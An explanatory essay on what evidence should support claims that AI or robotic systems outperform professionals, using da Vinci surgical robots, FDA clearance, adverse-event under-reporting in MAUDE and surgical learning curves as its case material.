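# What evidence should be required before claiming that an AI system outperforms human professionals

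## What surgical robots are and how machines are compared with professionals

Surgical robots are machines that hold and move instruments inside a patient's body during an operation. Nearly all of those now in hospitals move only when a surgeon moves them. American hospitals have bought them since 2000, and for much of that time surgeons and manufacturers have said robotic operations are better than the same operations done by hand. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the journalists who cover them, now similarly say that software outperforms doctors, drivers or lawyers. In both cases the question is how much evidence, and what kind, should be required before anyone believes the claim.

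Two examples show the difficulty of comparing machines with professionals. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, Fox Business, October 2026) describes a tool with more than twice the accuracy of general physicians on hard cases. Kirkpatrick and LaGrange's *Robotic Surgery* (2016) describes an older claim, about a surgical robot. A urologist told a 66-year-old man with prostate cancer that a robotic operation was the "best and safest" way to remove his prostate, with fewer complications and a faster return of erectile function. During the operation, the robot's arms did not respond as expected, and the procedure took twice as long as planned. The patient then bled heavily, and a second operation revealed damage to an artery in his pelvis.

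One patient's outcome, good or bad, cannot show whether the urologist was right. He had made a superiority claim, which is a claim that one way of doing a task gives better results than another by a stated measure. Such a claim needs a comparator, the person, team or method that the new option is compared with, and the urologist did not name one. Surgeons can also remove a prostate through one long incision (open surgery) or through several small ones with hand-held instruments (keyhole or laparoscopic surgery), and robotic surgery might give better results than one of these methods and only match the other.

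### How a da Vinci system works

The best-known surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the Californian company Intuitive. It builds on keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide and passes a camera and long, thin instruments through narrow tubes in the skin. A rigid instrument in such a tube can only tilt in two directions, roll, and slide in or out. The da Vinci also uses the gas, tubes and camera, but it holds the instruments on mechanical arms and gives them wrists that bend inside the body.

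Kirkpatrick and LaGrange describe a system with three parts. A mobile tower beside the patient carries four arms, one for the camera and three for instruments. A cart holds the light source and image-processing equipment. The surgeon sits at a console elsewhere in the operating room, looks through two lenses at a magnified three-dimensional image, and moves two handpieces. The instruments inside the patient follow those movements, and a filter removes much of the surgeon's tremor. Foot pedals control the electrical energy for cutting and sealing tissue, and let the surgeon reposition parts of the robot. An assistant at the bedside swaps instruments, holds tissue aside and applies suction.

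Surgeons control every movement of the robots in operating rooms, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), so the surgeon decides where to cut and whether to stop. A study of surgery with the da Vinci robot therefore compares a surgeon using one set of tools with a surgeon using another, and a difference in results may come from the tools, the surgeons or the teams around them.

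### Market clearance and spread

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the da Vinci onto the market in 2000 through a route called 510(k) clearance. This route requires a manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the old one and must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The da Vinci's manufacturer therefore had to compare it with existing equipment for keyhole surgery.

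The FDA can ask for clinical data under 510(k), but those data need only support equivalence. Intuitive did not have to prove that patients lived longer, healed better or had fewer complications than after other operations. Writers often call the da Vinci "approved", as Kirkpatrick and LaGrange do, but the FDA uses that word for a separate, stricter procedure for the highest-risk devices. "FDA approved" sounds to most people like a finding about benefit, and the FDA had not found that the robot was better than any alternative.

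Hospitals still bought the da Vinci robot. Surgeons performed about 570,000 da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2014. Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026) reports more than 3.1 million procedures in 2025 and 20 million patients in total. Intuitive (2026) told investors that 11,710 da Vinci systems were in place at the end of June 2026, 12% more than a year earlier.

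Claims about robots' share of all surgery need more care. Science Friday reported that robots are used in almost a quarter of all operations in the United States. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives a very similar figure, 24.2%, but only for minimally invasive abdominal operations, a much smaller pool. That figure comes from a national sample of hospital admissions between 2012 and 2019.

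### Robots that operate on their own

Researchers have also built machines that carry out parts of an operation themselves. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) dates this work back to PROBOT, a prostate robot from 1991. Work on soft tissue, which stretches and shifts when cut, came much later. In 2016 McKinley and colleagues used a research version of the da Vinci to find and remove rubber tumours from silicone pads. In 2022 a robot called STAR performed keyhole surgery on a live pig, using markers and planning rules that engineers had written for the task.

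More recent systems learn from examples. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes the best known of these, SRT-H, which Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical published in 2025 and ran on da Vinci hardware. One part of the software chooses the next step and puts it into words, and another turns that instruction and the camera image into movement. The team tested the robot on eight gallbladders outside a living body. Each test had 17 tasks, including finding the right duct and artery before cutting, and the robot completed all eight tests without human intervention. Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins' AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* described the tests as eight gallbladder removals. Science Friday more accurately referred to "a portion" of the operation, and the researchers claimed "step-level autonomy" in the abstract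 that Medical Brief reprinted.

By September 2026 a learned system had operated on live animals. Yee and colleagues in Seoul clipped sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits. They trained a policy (a program that turns camera images and instrument positions into movements) on those recordings and let it control two robot arms on four other rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, and pressed a key to tell the policy which phase of the operation it was in. In three rabbits the policy then went from the first approach to the final cut in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped the arms at the hand-over, before the policy had done anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

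The group does not claim full autonomy. It reports three successes in four rabbits, counting the fourth as a failure even though the fault was in the arm controller. Neither this experiment nor the one on gallbladders compared a robot with surgeons on living patients, so these impressive results cannot support a claim that robots outperform surgeons.

These research systems are more like AI that diagnoses or drives than like the da Vinci. A diagnostic program chooses the next test and names the disease, and a driverless car chooses when to brake. In both cases, the comparison is between the machine's judgement and a person's.

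### Kinds of study

Arguments about machines and professionals often use four kinds of evidence. The simplest is the incident report, an account of something that went wrong. The FDA collects such reports in a public database called MAUDE. A manufacturer or hospital enters the device, the date, the type of event (malfunction, injury or death) and a short description, such as a burnt piece of an instrument falling into the patient. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) analysed fourteen years of these reports in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* and warned that they cannot show whether robotic surgery has more complications than other surgery. Nobody files a report about an operation that went well, and the reports on the robot include no comparison with other surgery.

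An observational study compares groups that formed through ordinary choices. For example, researchers used US Medicare insurance claims to compare men who had open prostate removal with men who had minimally invasive removal. If surgeons steer younger and fitter men towards the robot, the robotic group will do better whatever the robot contributes. Statisticians call it confounding when people mistake the effect of a difference between the groups for an effect of the method. Researchers can adjust for age or weight if someone recorded them, but not for a surgeon's unrecorded hunch about who would cope well.

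In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which option. A hospital might take 300 men who could have either operation and randomly assign half to each. This tends to even out the differences between the groups, including those that nobody thought to measure. It doesn't correct for a badly chosen comparator, so a trial comparing experts using robots with novices using hand-held tools would still be unfair.

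Most headline claims about AI rest on benchmark tests, in which researchers score a system, and sometimes people, on a fixed set of tasks with known answers. For instance, King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, scored Microsoft's diagnostic system on published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Such a test costs little to repeat and endangers no one, but it scores only the answer and doesn't show what would have happened to a patient afterwards.

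### Reading the numbers

Any rate measured from a limited number of cases partly reflects luck. A 95% confidence interval is a range that researchers calculate by a method which, over many repeated studies, would capture the true value 95% of the time. In one of their simulator tests, Yee and colleagues saw 13 successes in 16 runs, or 81%, with an interval of 57% to 93%. The same formula applied to three successes in four rabbits gives roughly 30% to 95%, which is compatible with a system that usually fails and with one that almost never does. More cases narrow the interval but do not correct bias in how the cases were collected. Alemzadeh and colleagues estimated the rate of reported injuries and deaths at 74.2 to 92.7 per 100,000 robotic procedures, but that narrow range does not account for unreported events.

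Confidence intervals also distinguish superiority from non-inferiority, which means that one option is not worse than another by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. Suppose 10% of patients have complications after the usual operation, and the researchers decide before the trial to tolerate up to 3 percentage points more. If the interval for the new operation runs from 1.5 points fewer complications to 2.5 points more, the new operation is non-inferior, because the whole interval is within the margin. The trial does not show superiority, which would require the whole interval to lie on the side of fewer complications. An interval from 1.5 points fewer to 5 points more would establish neither, though the researchers could still truthfully report "no significant difference" in a press release. People often read that phrase as "equally good", but it can just as well mean that the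 trial was too small.

A surrogate outcome is a measure that stands in for the result people care about, such as blood loss in prostate surgery. Patients lose less blood in robotic than in open prostate surgery, but they mostly want to be rid of the cancer and to keep their continence and sexual function. Kirkpatrick and LaGrange found little evidence that robotic surgery has long-term benefits over open surgery.

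Software is also judged by surrogate measures, and one was misleading in the rabbit project. A quick way to check a policy is to measure how closely its predicted movements match those a surgeon made. As Yee and colleagues retrained more of the network that processes the camera image, this prediction error fell steadily from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained more than 10 millimetres away from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. The policy with the lowest prediction error was therefore the most dangerous in the series.

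### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The history of the da Vinci is useful for judging claims about AI because both sets of claims arose under similar conditions. The number of robotic procedures in the United States rose tenfold between 2006 and 2013, and a hospital may buy the machine and train its staff before a slow study is finished. The companies selling these products also have an interest in the findings. Intuitive writes of a future of care that is "less invasive and profoundly better", and Microsoft's own researchers produced the results on Microsoft's diagnostic tool.

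The product also keeps changing. More than half of the da Vinci systems that Intuitive placed in the second quarter of 2026 were the latest model, the da Vinci 5, so a long-term study of patients operated on ten years ago covers an older machine. AI developers replace their models much faster, often within months. When a professional uses the tool, the results also depend on that person's skill. Kirkpatrick and LaGrange attribute surgical outcomes mainly to the surgeon's skill and experience, whatever the technology, and a doctor can likewise use a diagnostic program well or badly.

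The analogy between surgical robots and AI is limited because the surgeon makes the decisions in a da Vinci operation, and any poor judgement is the surgeon's. Trial results for robotic surgery, good or bad, are therefore no evidence of how well AI diagnoses. People can learn from the record of robotic surgery how claims go beyond their evidence, but very little about what AI can do.

A diagnostic program's results are also easier to reproduce at other hospitals than a surgical robot's, because each hospital gets the same program that the developer tested. A hospital that buys a da Vinci does not get the surgeons who produced the published results, and its own staff have to build up experience case by case. However, a flaw in a diagnostic program can affect every hospital that uses it at once.

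Software is also easier to test. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a simulator, running each 16 times for at most 15 seconds, or about two hours of simulated operating in total. No one could put 31 designs of a surgical robot through trials on patients. A software developer therefore has less excuse for missing evidence than Intuitive had in 2000, at least when a computer can generate that evidence. The same project also shows the limits of such evidence. The group had planned for a second program to recognise the phase of the operation from the video, so that the surgeon would not have to. When the endoscope was used on the live rabbits, the program agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of the policy's control steps, and the surgeon had to indicate the phase by pressing keys.

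## How adverse events are reported, missed and counted

An adverse event is a harm or malfunction during the use of a device, whether or not the device caused it. In the United States, most public information about such events comes from the FDA's MAUDE database. MAUDE is a form of passive surveillance, so the FDA waits for others to notice and report events. The number of reports therefore depends on how reliably people notice and report events, as well as on how often devices harm patients.

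### From the operating room to MAUDE

In 2010 Anupama Raaman, from Phoenix, had a hysterectomy with a da Vinci robot. Two days later doctors found a hole in her intestine, and she spent four months in hospital with complications including septic shock and kidney failure. Bloomberg's reporters searched MAUDE three years later and found no report matching her injury, according to Claims Journal (2013), which carried their investigation.

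The FDA cannot force a surgeon to report an injury involving a medical device. The hospital does have a duty to report, but usually not to the FDA. Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a hospital that suspects a device contributed to a patient's death has ten working days to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer. It reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer, unless it doesn't know who made the device, and it doesn't have to report malfunctions.

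The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The deadline for the most urgent hazards is five working days. The regulation, eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, covers information "from any source", including lawsuits and calls from hospitals.

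These periods start when the hospital or company becomes aware of the event. Intuitive told Bloomberg that it first heard of Raaman's injury on 17 October 2013, through a legal claim. It could therefore report the injury more than three years after the operation and still meet the deadline.

An injury can go unreported long before the manufacturer could learn of it. Someone has to connect a hole in the intestine with the robot, when the surgeon may simply have cut too far. David Challoner, who helped write an Institute of Medicine report on device regulation, told Bloomberg that "every link in the chain has a reason not to report." Michol Cooper, Martin Makary and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University studied reports on the da Vinci in 2013 and explained why some are missing. According to Dubeck's *Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, their reasons were that poor surgical skill is hard to separate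 from a device fault, and that there is little oversight and little incentive to report.

Surveys and official counts also suggest that many events go unreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health workers and found that about 45% had come across an adverse event involving a medical device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from overlapping but different sets of surveys, and results varied widely between surveys. The number of US hospitals that sent the FDA at least one device report fell from 823 in 2003 to 519 in 2007.

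Reports that are filed may have the wrong label. Michael Grasso had robotic prostate surgery in 2010, and Intuitive filed a report that listed system error codes and no injury. The company said it learned only in March 2013, from his lawsuit, that he claimed nerve damage in several limbs. Alemzadeh and colleagues used software to find mislabelled events. It searched the written descriptions for words such as "burn" and "bleeding" and checked whether the sentence negated them. They found 160 events with patient injuries that reporters had filed as "malfunction" or "other".

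One report can also cover many patients. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* describes an exemption the FDA gave Intuitive within months of the Johns Hopkins study. The company filed a single public report and sent the FDA a spreadsheet summarising about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits, some from as early as 2004. Alemzadeh and colleagues had found 1,391 reports labelled as injuries in fourteen years of MAUDE, about the same as the number of alleged injuries covered by this one report. Alemzadeh told KFF Health News that she had not known about the exemption.

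### What a reported rate measures

A simple identity describes the effect of these losses:

**reported rate = true rate × probability of reporting**

Suppose two surgical robots each injure 200 patients in every 100,000 operations. Hospitals and the manufacturer report 20% of the injuries from robot A and 40% of those from robot B. MAUDE will then show 40 injuries per 100,000 operations for A and 80 for B, so B looks twice as dangerous although the robots are equally safe. If B injured only 120 patients per 100,000, it would be safer than A but still look worse, with a reported rate of 48.

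The reported injury rate is the true rate multiplied by the probability that an injury is reported, so nobody can calculate the true rate without a separate estimate of that probability. This formula is a simplification, because it assumes that each report describes a real injury and that nobody reports the same injury twice. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that the reports alone cannot establish how often an event happens or what caused it.

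The review *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* still presents the MAUDE figures of Alemzadeh and colleagues under the heading of "incidence", the rate at which events actually occur. Alemzadeh and colleagues themselves called their rates lower bounds. They are reasonable lower bounds for harm during robotic operations, but not for harm caused by the robot. Of the 86 deaths in the reports up to 2012, the reporters attributed 43 to the inherent risks of surgery and gave no cause for another 27.

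### Why counts from one database differ

Cooper and colleagues found 245 reports of injury or death (174 injuries and 71 deaths) for January 2000 to August 2012, when surgeons did about a million robotic operations. Makary argued that so few reports were implausible for such a complex technology (Health Data Management, *Hopkins Researchers Say Robot Events May Be Underreported*).

The group then checked MAUDE against court records and news stories and found eight cases that had gone wrong. Five had no report. *Complications of Robotic Surgery Underreported* (Lowes, 2013) describes the other three. One was reported to the FDA 930 days after the operation. The other two were reported only after the press had covered the patients' deaths, one of them 292 days after the operation. The eight cases prove that some adverse events go unreported, but they cannot establish what share, because most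 injured patients never sue or speak to a journalist.

Intuitive objected that the study gave a "misleading impression" of systematic failure. KFF Health News' *As Robot-Assisted Surgery Expands, Are Patients And Providers Getting Enough Information?* quotes the company's reply that it can report events only "after it becomes aware of them". Intuitive also challenged the researchers to measure under-reporting in open and keyhole surgery. That is a fair request for comparison, because a scalpel slip in open surgery involves no faulty device and is therefore unlikely to enter MAUDE.

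Other groups have counted very different totals in the same database. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Implications of Robotic Surgery*, counted 4,798 reports up to the end of 2012. Their later and better-known paper counted 10,624 up to the end of 2013. Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, found 66,651 between January 2015 and June 2025.

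| Study | Period | All reports | Injuries and deaths | Operations | Reported injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues (2013) | January 2000 to August 2012 | not counted | 245 | about 1 million | about 25 |
| Alemzadeh and colleagues (2013) | 2000 to 2012 | 4,798 | 496 | estimated for each year | about 50 in 2012 |
| Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) | 2000 to 2013 | 10,624 | 1,535 | 1.75 million | about 88 |
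| Hsieh and Huang (2025) | January 2015 to June 2025 | 66,651 | about 9,300 | 15.9 million | about 58 |

Much of the gap between 245 and 4,798 arises because Cooper and colleagues counted only injuries and deaths, while most reports describe malfunctions that hurt nobody. The proper comparison for 245 is 496, a count that covers five more months. The rest of the difference probably comes from how each group searched and sorted the records.

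The denominators differ as well. Alemzadeh and colleagues divided by the number of operations in the United States. Hsieh and Huang's 15.9 million must include operations in other countries, because Intuitive counts only about 21 million da Vinci patients worldwide in total. If injuries abroad are less likely to be reported to the FDA, including those operations lowers the reported rate. The fall from 88 to 58 is therefore not evidence that robotic surgery became safer.

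### Whether reporting practice explains the rise

Alemzadeh and colleagues found that the number of reports per year grew about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while the number of operations grew tenfold. Reports per operation therefore rose roughly threefold. Either the robot was harming or failing patients more often, or people were reporting a larger share of events.

The manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, attributed the increase in reports to a change in its reporting practice. It announced in March 2013 that since September 2012 it had been reporting many more malfunctions, most often broken instrument cables (Intuitive Surgical, 2013). Staff can quickly replace an instrument with a broken cable, and the company said that none of these malfunctions involved a reportable injury or death. It had also moved some events from "other" to "serious injury", which alone would raise the number of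 injuries in MAUDE even if no more patients were harmed.

About 98% of the reports came from manufacturers and distributors, so a new policy at one company could change the whole record. Publicity and lawsuits also encouraged reports. CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reported that the FDA received 3,697 reports on robotic surgery between January and early November 2013, compared with 1,595 in all of 2012. Worldwide robotic operations rose by only 18% in the first nine months of 2013.

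Alemzadeh and colleagues disputed the company's account in their 2013 report. They pointed out that the number of reports had also jumped earlier, between 2006 and 2007, and argued that a broken instrument is a failure of the surgical system even if the arms and console still work. Both objections are sound, but neither shows that injuries became more common.

The dates of the injuries support the company's explanation. In the 2013 report, injuries and deaths appeared to rise from 13 per 100,000 operations in 2004 to about 50 in 2012. In the 2016 paper, which included another year of reports and sorted events by the date they happened, the rate was roughly constant from 2007. MAUDE received 938 of the 1,391 injury reports in 2013 alone, and many of those must have concerned earlier operations.

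Sorting adverse events by the date they happened always leaves the latest years incomplete, because some events have not yet been reported. In November 2013 Intuitive published an analysis by event date that showed the rate of adverse events falling from 2010 to 2013. People had had more than three years to report an injury from early 2010, but only weeks to report one from October 2013, so the rate could appear to fall even if the risk to patients had stayed the same.

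Changes in reporting therefore explain much of the rise, and the evidence that the danger grew is weak. But the constant rate of reported injuries doesn't prove that the true rate was constant. Surgeons may have become safer while reporting became more complete, which would have kept the reported rate steady.

### The single-port robot

Hsieh and Huang's most striking result concerns the da Vinci SP, a model that passes its camera and instruments through a single opening. They compared it with the more common X and Xi models, which use several. For each operation, reports of injury were 29.9 times as common with the SP. Reports of death were 6.2 times as common, conversions 9.4 times and abandoned procedures 16.1 times. (A conversion means giving up a robotic or keyhole operation part-way and finishing it by another method.)

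The SP may really be more dangerous. Surgeons may also use it for different operations or on sicker patients, or may have less practice with it. Hospitals and the manufacturer may watch a newer model more closely. The estimated number of SP operations could also be wrong, and an estimate of half the true number would double all four ratios.

The reporting identity helps to test these explanations. The ratio of two devices' reported rates equals the ratio of their true rates multiplied by the ratio of their reporting probabilities. If the SP injured patients as often as the older X and Xi, injuries with the SP would have to be 29.9 times as likely to be reported. Because no probability can exceed 100%, people would be reporting at most 3.3% of injuries with the X and Xi. That is low, but the available evidence doesn't rule it out.

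Deaths are harder to overlook, and hospitals must report suspected device-related deaths directly to the FDA. For reporting alone to explain the ratio of 6.2, at least 84% of the relevant deaths with the older models would have to be unreported. A wrong estimate of the number of operations could have inflated the ratios for both deaths and injuries, but only by the same factor, so it cannot explain why the ratio for injuries is so much larger.

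These results are a good reason to investigate the SP, but they don't show that it is 30 times as dangerous. Hsieh and Huang call for a registry that follows patients forward in time, which could record who had each operation and how sick they were beforehand.

### Reports beside complete series of patients

Some hospitals have published results for every robotic operation they did over a period. Alemzadeh and colleagues compared such results with reports in the MAUDE database. The hospitals recorded malfunctions in an average of 3% of operations, while malfunction reports in MAUDE amounted to 0.46% of operations. If the hospitals were typical, about 15% of malfunctions reached the database.

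The gap is wider for conversions. Hospitals converted an average of 0.9% of operations because of equipment failure. MAUDE contained 780 reports of conversion for about 1.75 million operations, or 0.04%. The reporting rules explain some of this gap, since hospitals are not required to report malfunctions and a conversion may not injure anyone. Many of the hospital series also covered early machines and surgeons who were new to them.

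The difference is even larger for patient harm. Reported injuries and deaths came to less than 0.1% of operations, while the lowest complication rate that Alemzadeh and colleagues found in earlier studies of robotic surgery was 2%. Other series show much higher rates, such as the 26% overall complication rate that Dubeck cites for the first 100 robotic prostate removals at the University of Pittsburgh. Doctors in that series counted infections, blood clots in the lungs, urine leaks and bowels that were slow to start working again.

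Many of those complications can follow any major operation, and a manufacturer has no duty to report them unless its device may have contributed. The comparison therefore does not show that MAUDE misses more than 99% of the injuries it should contain. But a patient who took the reported injury rate of 0.08% as the chance of a complication would greatly underestimate the risk.

Dubeck also examined reports that hospitals sent to a patient safety agency in Pennsylvania, which collects reports of harm from any cause. Between 2005 and March 2014, the agency received 722 reports that directly involved robotic surgery. A patient was injured or died in 177 of them, and hospitals attributed only one of those 177 to equipment. The most common injury was an unintended cut or puncture.

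MAUDE gives almost the opposite impression. Alemzadeh and colleagues found a device malfunction in 62% of the injury reports they reviewed by hand. The operations were of the same kind, but device makers file reports about their devices, whereas hospitals report what happened to patients. A safety record limited to equipment faults would leave out most of the harm in the Pennsylvania reports, harm that matters to anyone choosing between robotic surgery and another method.

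### Late reports

Late reporting is easier to measure than failure to report, because most reports include the date the manufacturer learned of the event. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) compared that date with the date the FDA received the report. They examined 4.4 million first reports on all kinds of medical devices from September 2019 to December 2022.

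Manufacturers filed 71% of the reports within 30 days, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% after 180 days. The late reports, about 600,000 in total, included 1,004 deaths. Another 685,094 reports, or 15.5%, had missing or impossible dates, so nobody can tell whether they were late.

BMJ Group's press release for the study, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, opens with a count of more than 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline, but that count includes undated reports as well as late ones. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late, which is already serious.

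Becton Dickinson, Medtronic and Dentsply accounted for more than half of the late reports, according to Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, so we can infer little about Intuitive from this finding. Late reports often arrived in large batches. In one case, all the late reports on a glucose monitor reached the FDA in the month its maker issued a recall. Anyone who had checked MAUDE a month earlier would have seen a much better safety record for the device.

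Even these figures leave out part of the delay, because the researchers could measure only the time after the manufacturer learned of an event. A report of Raaman's injury would have counted as on time if Intuitive had filed it within 30 days of her legal claim.

### Warnings and registries

MAUDE is more useful for discovering that something can go wrong than for estimating how often it does, because reports can reveal a hazard even when the number of operations is unknown. For example, da Vinci instruments that cut with electricity have an insulating cover to protect the surrounding organs. If the cover is damaged, a spark can jump through it and burn the patient. Complaints and adverse event reports about such burns led Intuitive to write to its customers in October 2011 with advice on using the covers.

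The same case shows how a warning can be delayed. In its *Warning Letter* (2013), the FDA found that Intuitive had failed to tell the agency about that action, which the company reported only in April 2013. The growing number of reports did lead the FDA to survey surgeons about the robot, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Investigates Adverse Events Reported With Da Vinci Robot*. William Maisel, then chief scientist of the FDA's device centre, told Bloomberg that under-reporting doesn't make the data useless. That is true for finding new hazards, but an absence of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe.

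Adverse events can be reported and still be missing from public counts, as happened with surgical staplers. Surgeon Douglas Kwazneski saw a stapler lock up during an operation, searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, for similar failures and found nothing. The FDA had allowed stapler makers to send many of their reports to a database hidden from the public. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. The FDA released 5.7 million previously hidden reports on medical devices in June 2019.

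A registry avoids much of this problem because it enrols every patient who receives a device and follows them whether or not anything goes wrong, so it counts patients as well as failures. By 2007, Australia's hip replacement registry had detected a high failure rate in one metal hip. Johnson & Johnson cited figures from the British registry when it recalled two metal hips in 2010. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research group in Washington, told Bloomberg that without these registries surgeons would probably still be implanting most of those hips.

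Everhart and colleagues propose active surveillance, in which researchers search for harm in records that hospitals and insurers already keep. Each device would have a code in the patient's record, so researchers could find everyone treated with it and look for later operations, infections or deaths. This would not depend on a surgeon deciding to file a report. It would still compare groups formed by ordinary treatment choices rather than random assignment. Individual reports would remain useful because the records may not show what went wrong in the operating room.

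### Reports on AI systems

An AI program that counts as a medical device falls under the same FDA reporting rules as a surgical robot. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted reports on software that is a medical device in its own right, whether or not it uses AI. The FDA's MAUDE database received 215 such reports between 2015 and 2019, out of 5.1 million for all devices. The count excludes software built into other machines, and nobody can judge from it whether the programs were safe without knowing how often people used them.

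People are likely to miss failures of diagnostic software. A burnt bowel usually brings the patient back to hospital within days, but a program that overlooks a tumour leaves no broken part behind, and the radiologist who agreed with it may never learn of the mistake. When the cancer appears two years later, the doctors treating it have little reason to look up what the program showed. StarFish Medical, a medical device design company, also warns that people will often fail to recognise AI failures or will miscategorise them in MAUDE. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but its argument is plausible.

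MAUDE also has no matching record for professionals. A radiologist who misses a tumour without using software has no device to report. If researchers compared the reports on an AI program with the absence of reports on radiologists, the program would look worse however well it performed. A developer would make the opposite mistake by citing a low number of reports as proof that its program is safer than a doctor.

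Newer laws require reports on some AI systems outside medicine. Under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of "high-risk" systems must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, on which this duty depends. The EU's older device regulations still govern most reports of physical harm involving AI in medical devices.

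The United States has no general duty to report AI incidents and relies on rules for particular uses. The FDA has reporting rules for medical devices, and the federal road safety agency requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

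None of these rules requires an incident report to include how much the system was used. To calculate an incident rate for a driverless car, researchers need to know how many miles it drove and on what kind of road. For a program that looks for cancer, they need to know how many patients it assessed and how many of them had the disease.

Developers could count uses more easily than a robot's manufacturer could, because software can record every use automatically. But that record doesn't include whether each answer was right. A developer may know that its program read 100,000 scans, but the hospitals have the records of which patients later developed cancer. Someone has to link the two sets of records before anyone can calculate how often the program missed the disease.

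## How learning curves distort comparisons

Even a complete record of every operation and injury could mislead, because results depend partly on how often a surgeon has done the operation before. The change in results as a surgeon or team gains experience with a method is called a learning curve. *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology* (Chahal, Aydin and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the aircraft industry in 1936, where production improved as the workforce gained experience. People using a new method are usually near the start of the curve, while those using the old one may have reached the end of it years ago. If a study finds a difference between the two methods, it may therefore be due to the difference in experience.

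### What surgeons learn and how researchers measure it

A surgeon new to the da Vinci surgical robot has to learn to control instruments from a console, often judging by eye how hard the instruments are pulling on tissue. Bedside staff have to learn to position the arms, swap instruments, and move the robot away quickly in an emergency.

Surgeons also learn which patients to choose. Dubeck cites a series of 250 robotic bladder removals at the University of North Carolina, after which the researchers advised newcomers to do only simple cases until they had passed their learning curve. That protects patients, but it also hides some of the learning, because complication rates may not change if surgeons take on harder cases as fast as their skill improves.

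Chahal and colleagues list four main ways to measure the curve. Researchers can plot the results in order and look for a bend, compare the averages of successive batches of operations, fit a regression (an equation that links results to the number of earlier operations), or keep a cumulative sum. In the studies they reviewed, the learning curve for operating time in robotic prostate removal ranged from 10 operations to 250. Researchers defined success differently, and 55 of the 97 studies followed a single surgeon. Operating time, the most common measure, is only a surrogate, since a surgeon may become fast long before becoming good at removing cancer.

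The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, tracks a surgeon's results against a fixed standard, case by case:

**S_t = sum of (outcome − expected rate) for cases 1 to t**

The outcome is 1 if the patient has a complication and 0 if not. If the expected complication rate is 20%, each complication raises the sum by 0.8, and each operation without one lowers it by 0.2. In this example, a surgeon's first, third and fifth patients have complications.

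| Case | Outcome | Outcome − 0.2 | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1 | +0.8 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

The final value of 1.0 means one complication more than expected, three instead of two. The peak at case 5 could easily be luck, even though it looks like the end of the learning curve on a graph. A surgeon whose true complication rate stayed at 20% would complete five operations in a row without a complication 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

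The curve also depends on the expected complication rate. If that rate is 20%, the sum will tend to keep rising even for a surgeon who improves from 40% to 25%, because it falls only when results are better than expected. A run of easy patients can also look like growing skill. Researchers can allow for that by giving each patient a separate expected rate based on age and disease.

### Experience and cancer recurrence

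*The surgical learning curve for prostate cancer control after radical prostatectomy* (Vickers, Bianco and colleagues, 2007) measured surgeons' learning by whether their patients' cancer returned. It covered 7,765 men whose prostates were removed by 72 surgeons at four American academic centres, almost all before robotic surgery was common. A cancer counted as having returned if the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein made by prostate tissue, rose after the operation. After adjustment for how advanced each cancer had been, the predicted risk of recurrence within five years was 17.9% if the surgeon had done 10 earlier operations and 10.7% if the surgeon had done 250, a difference of 7.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 10.1).

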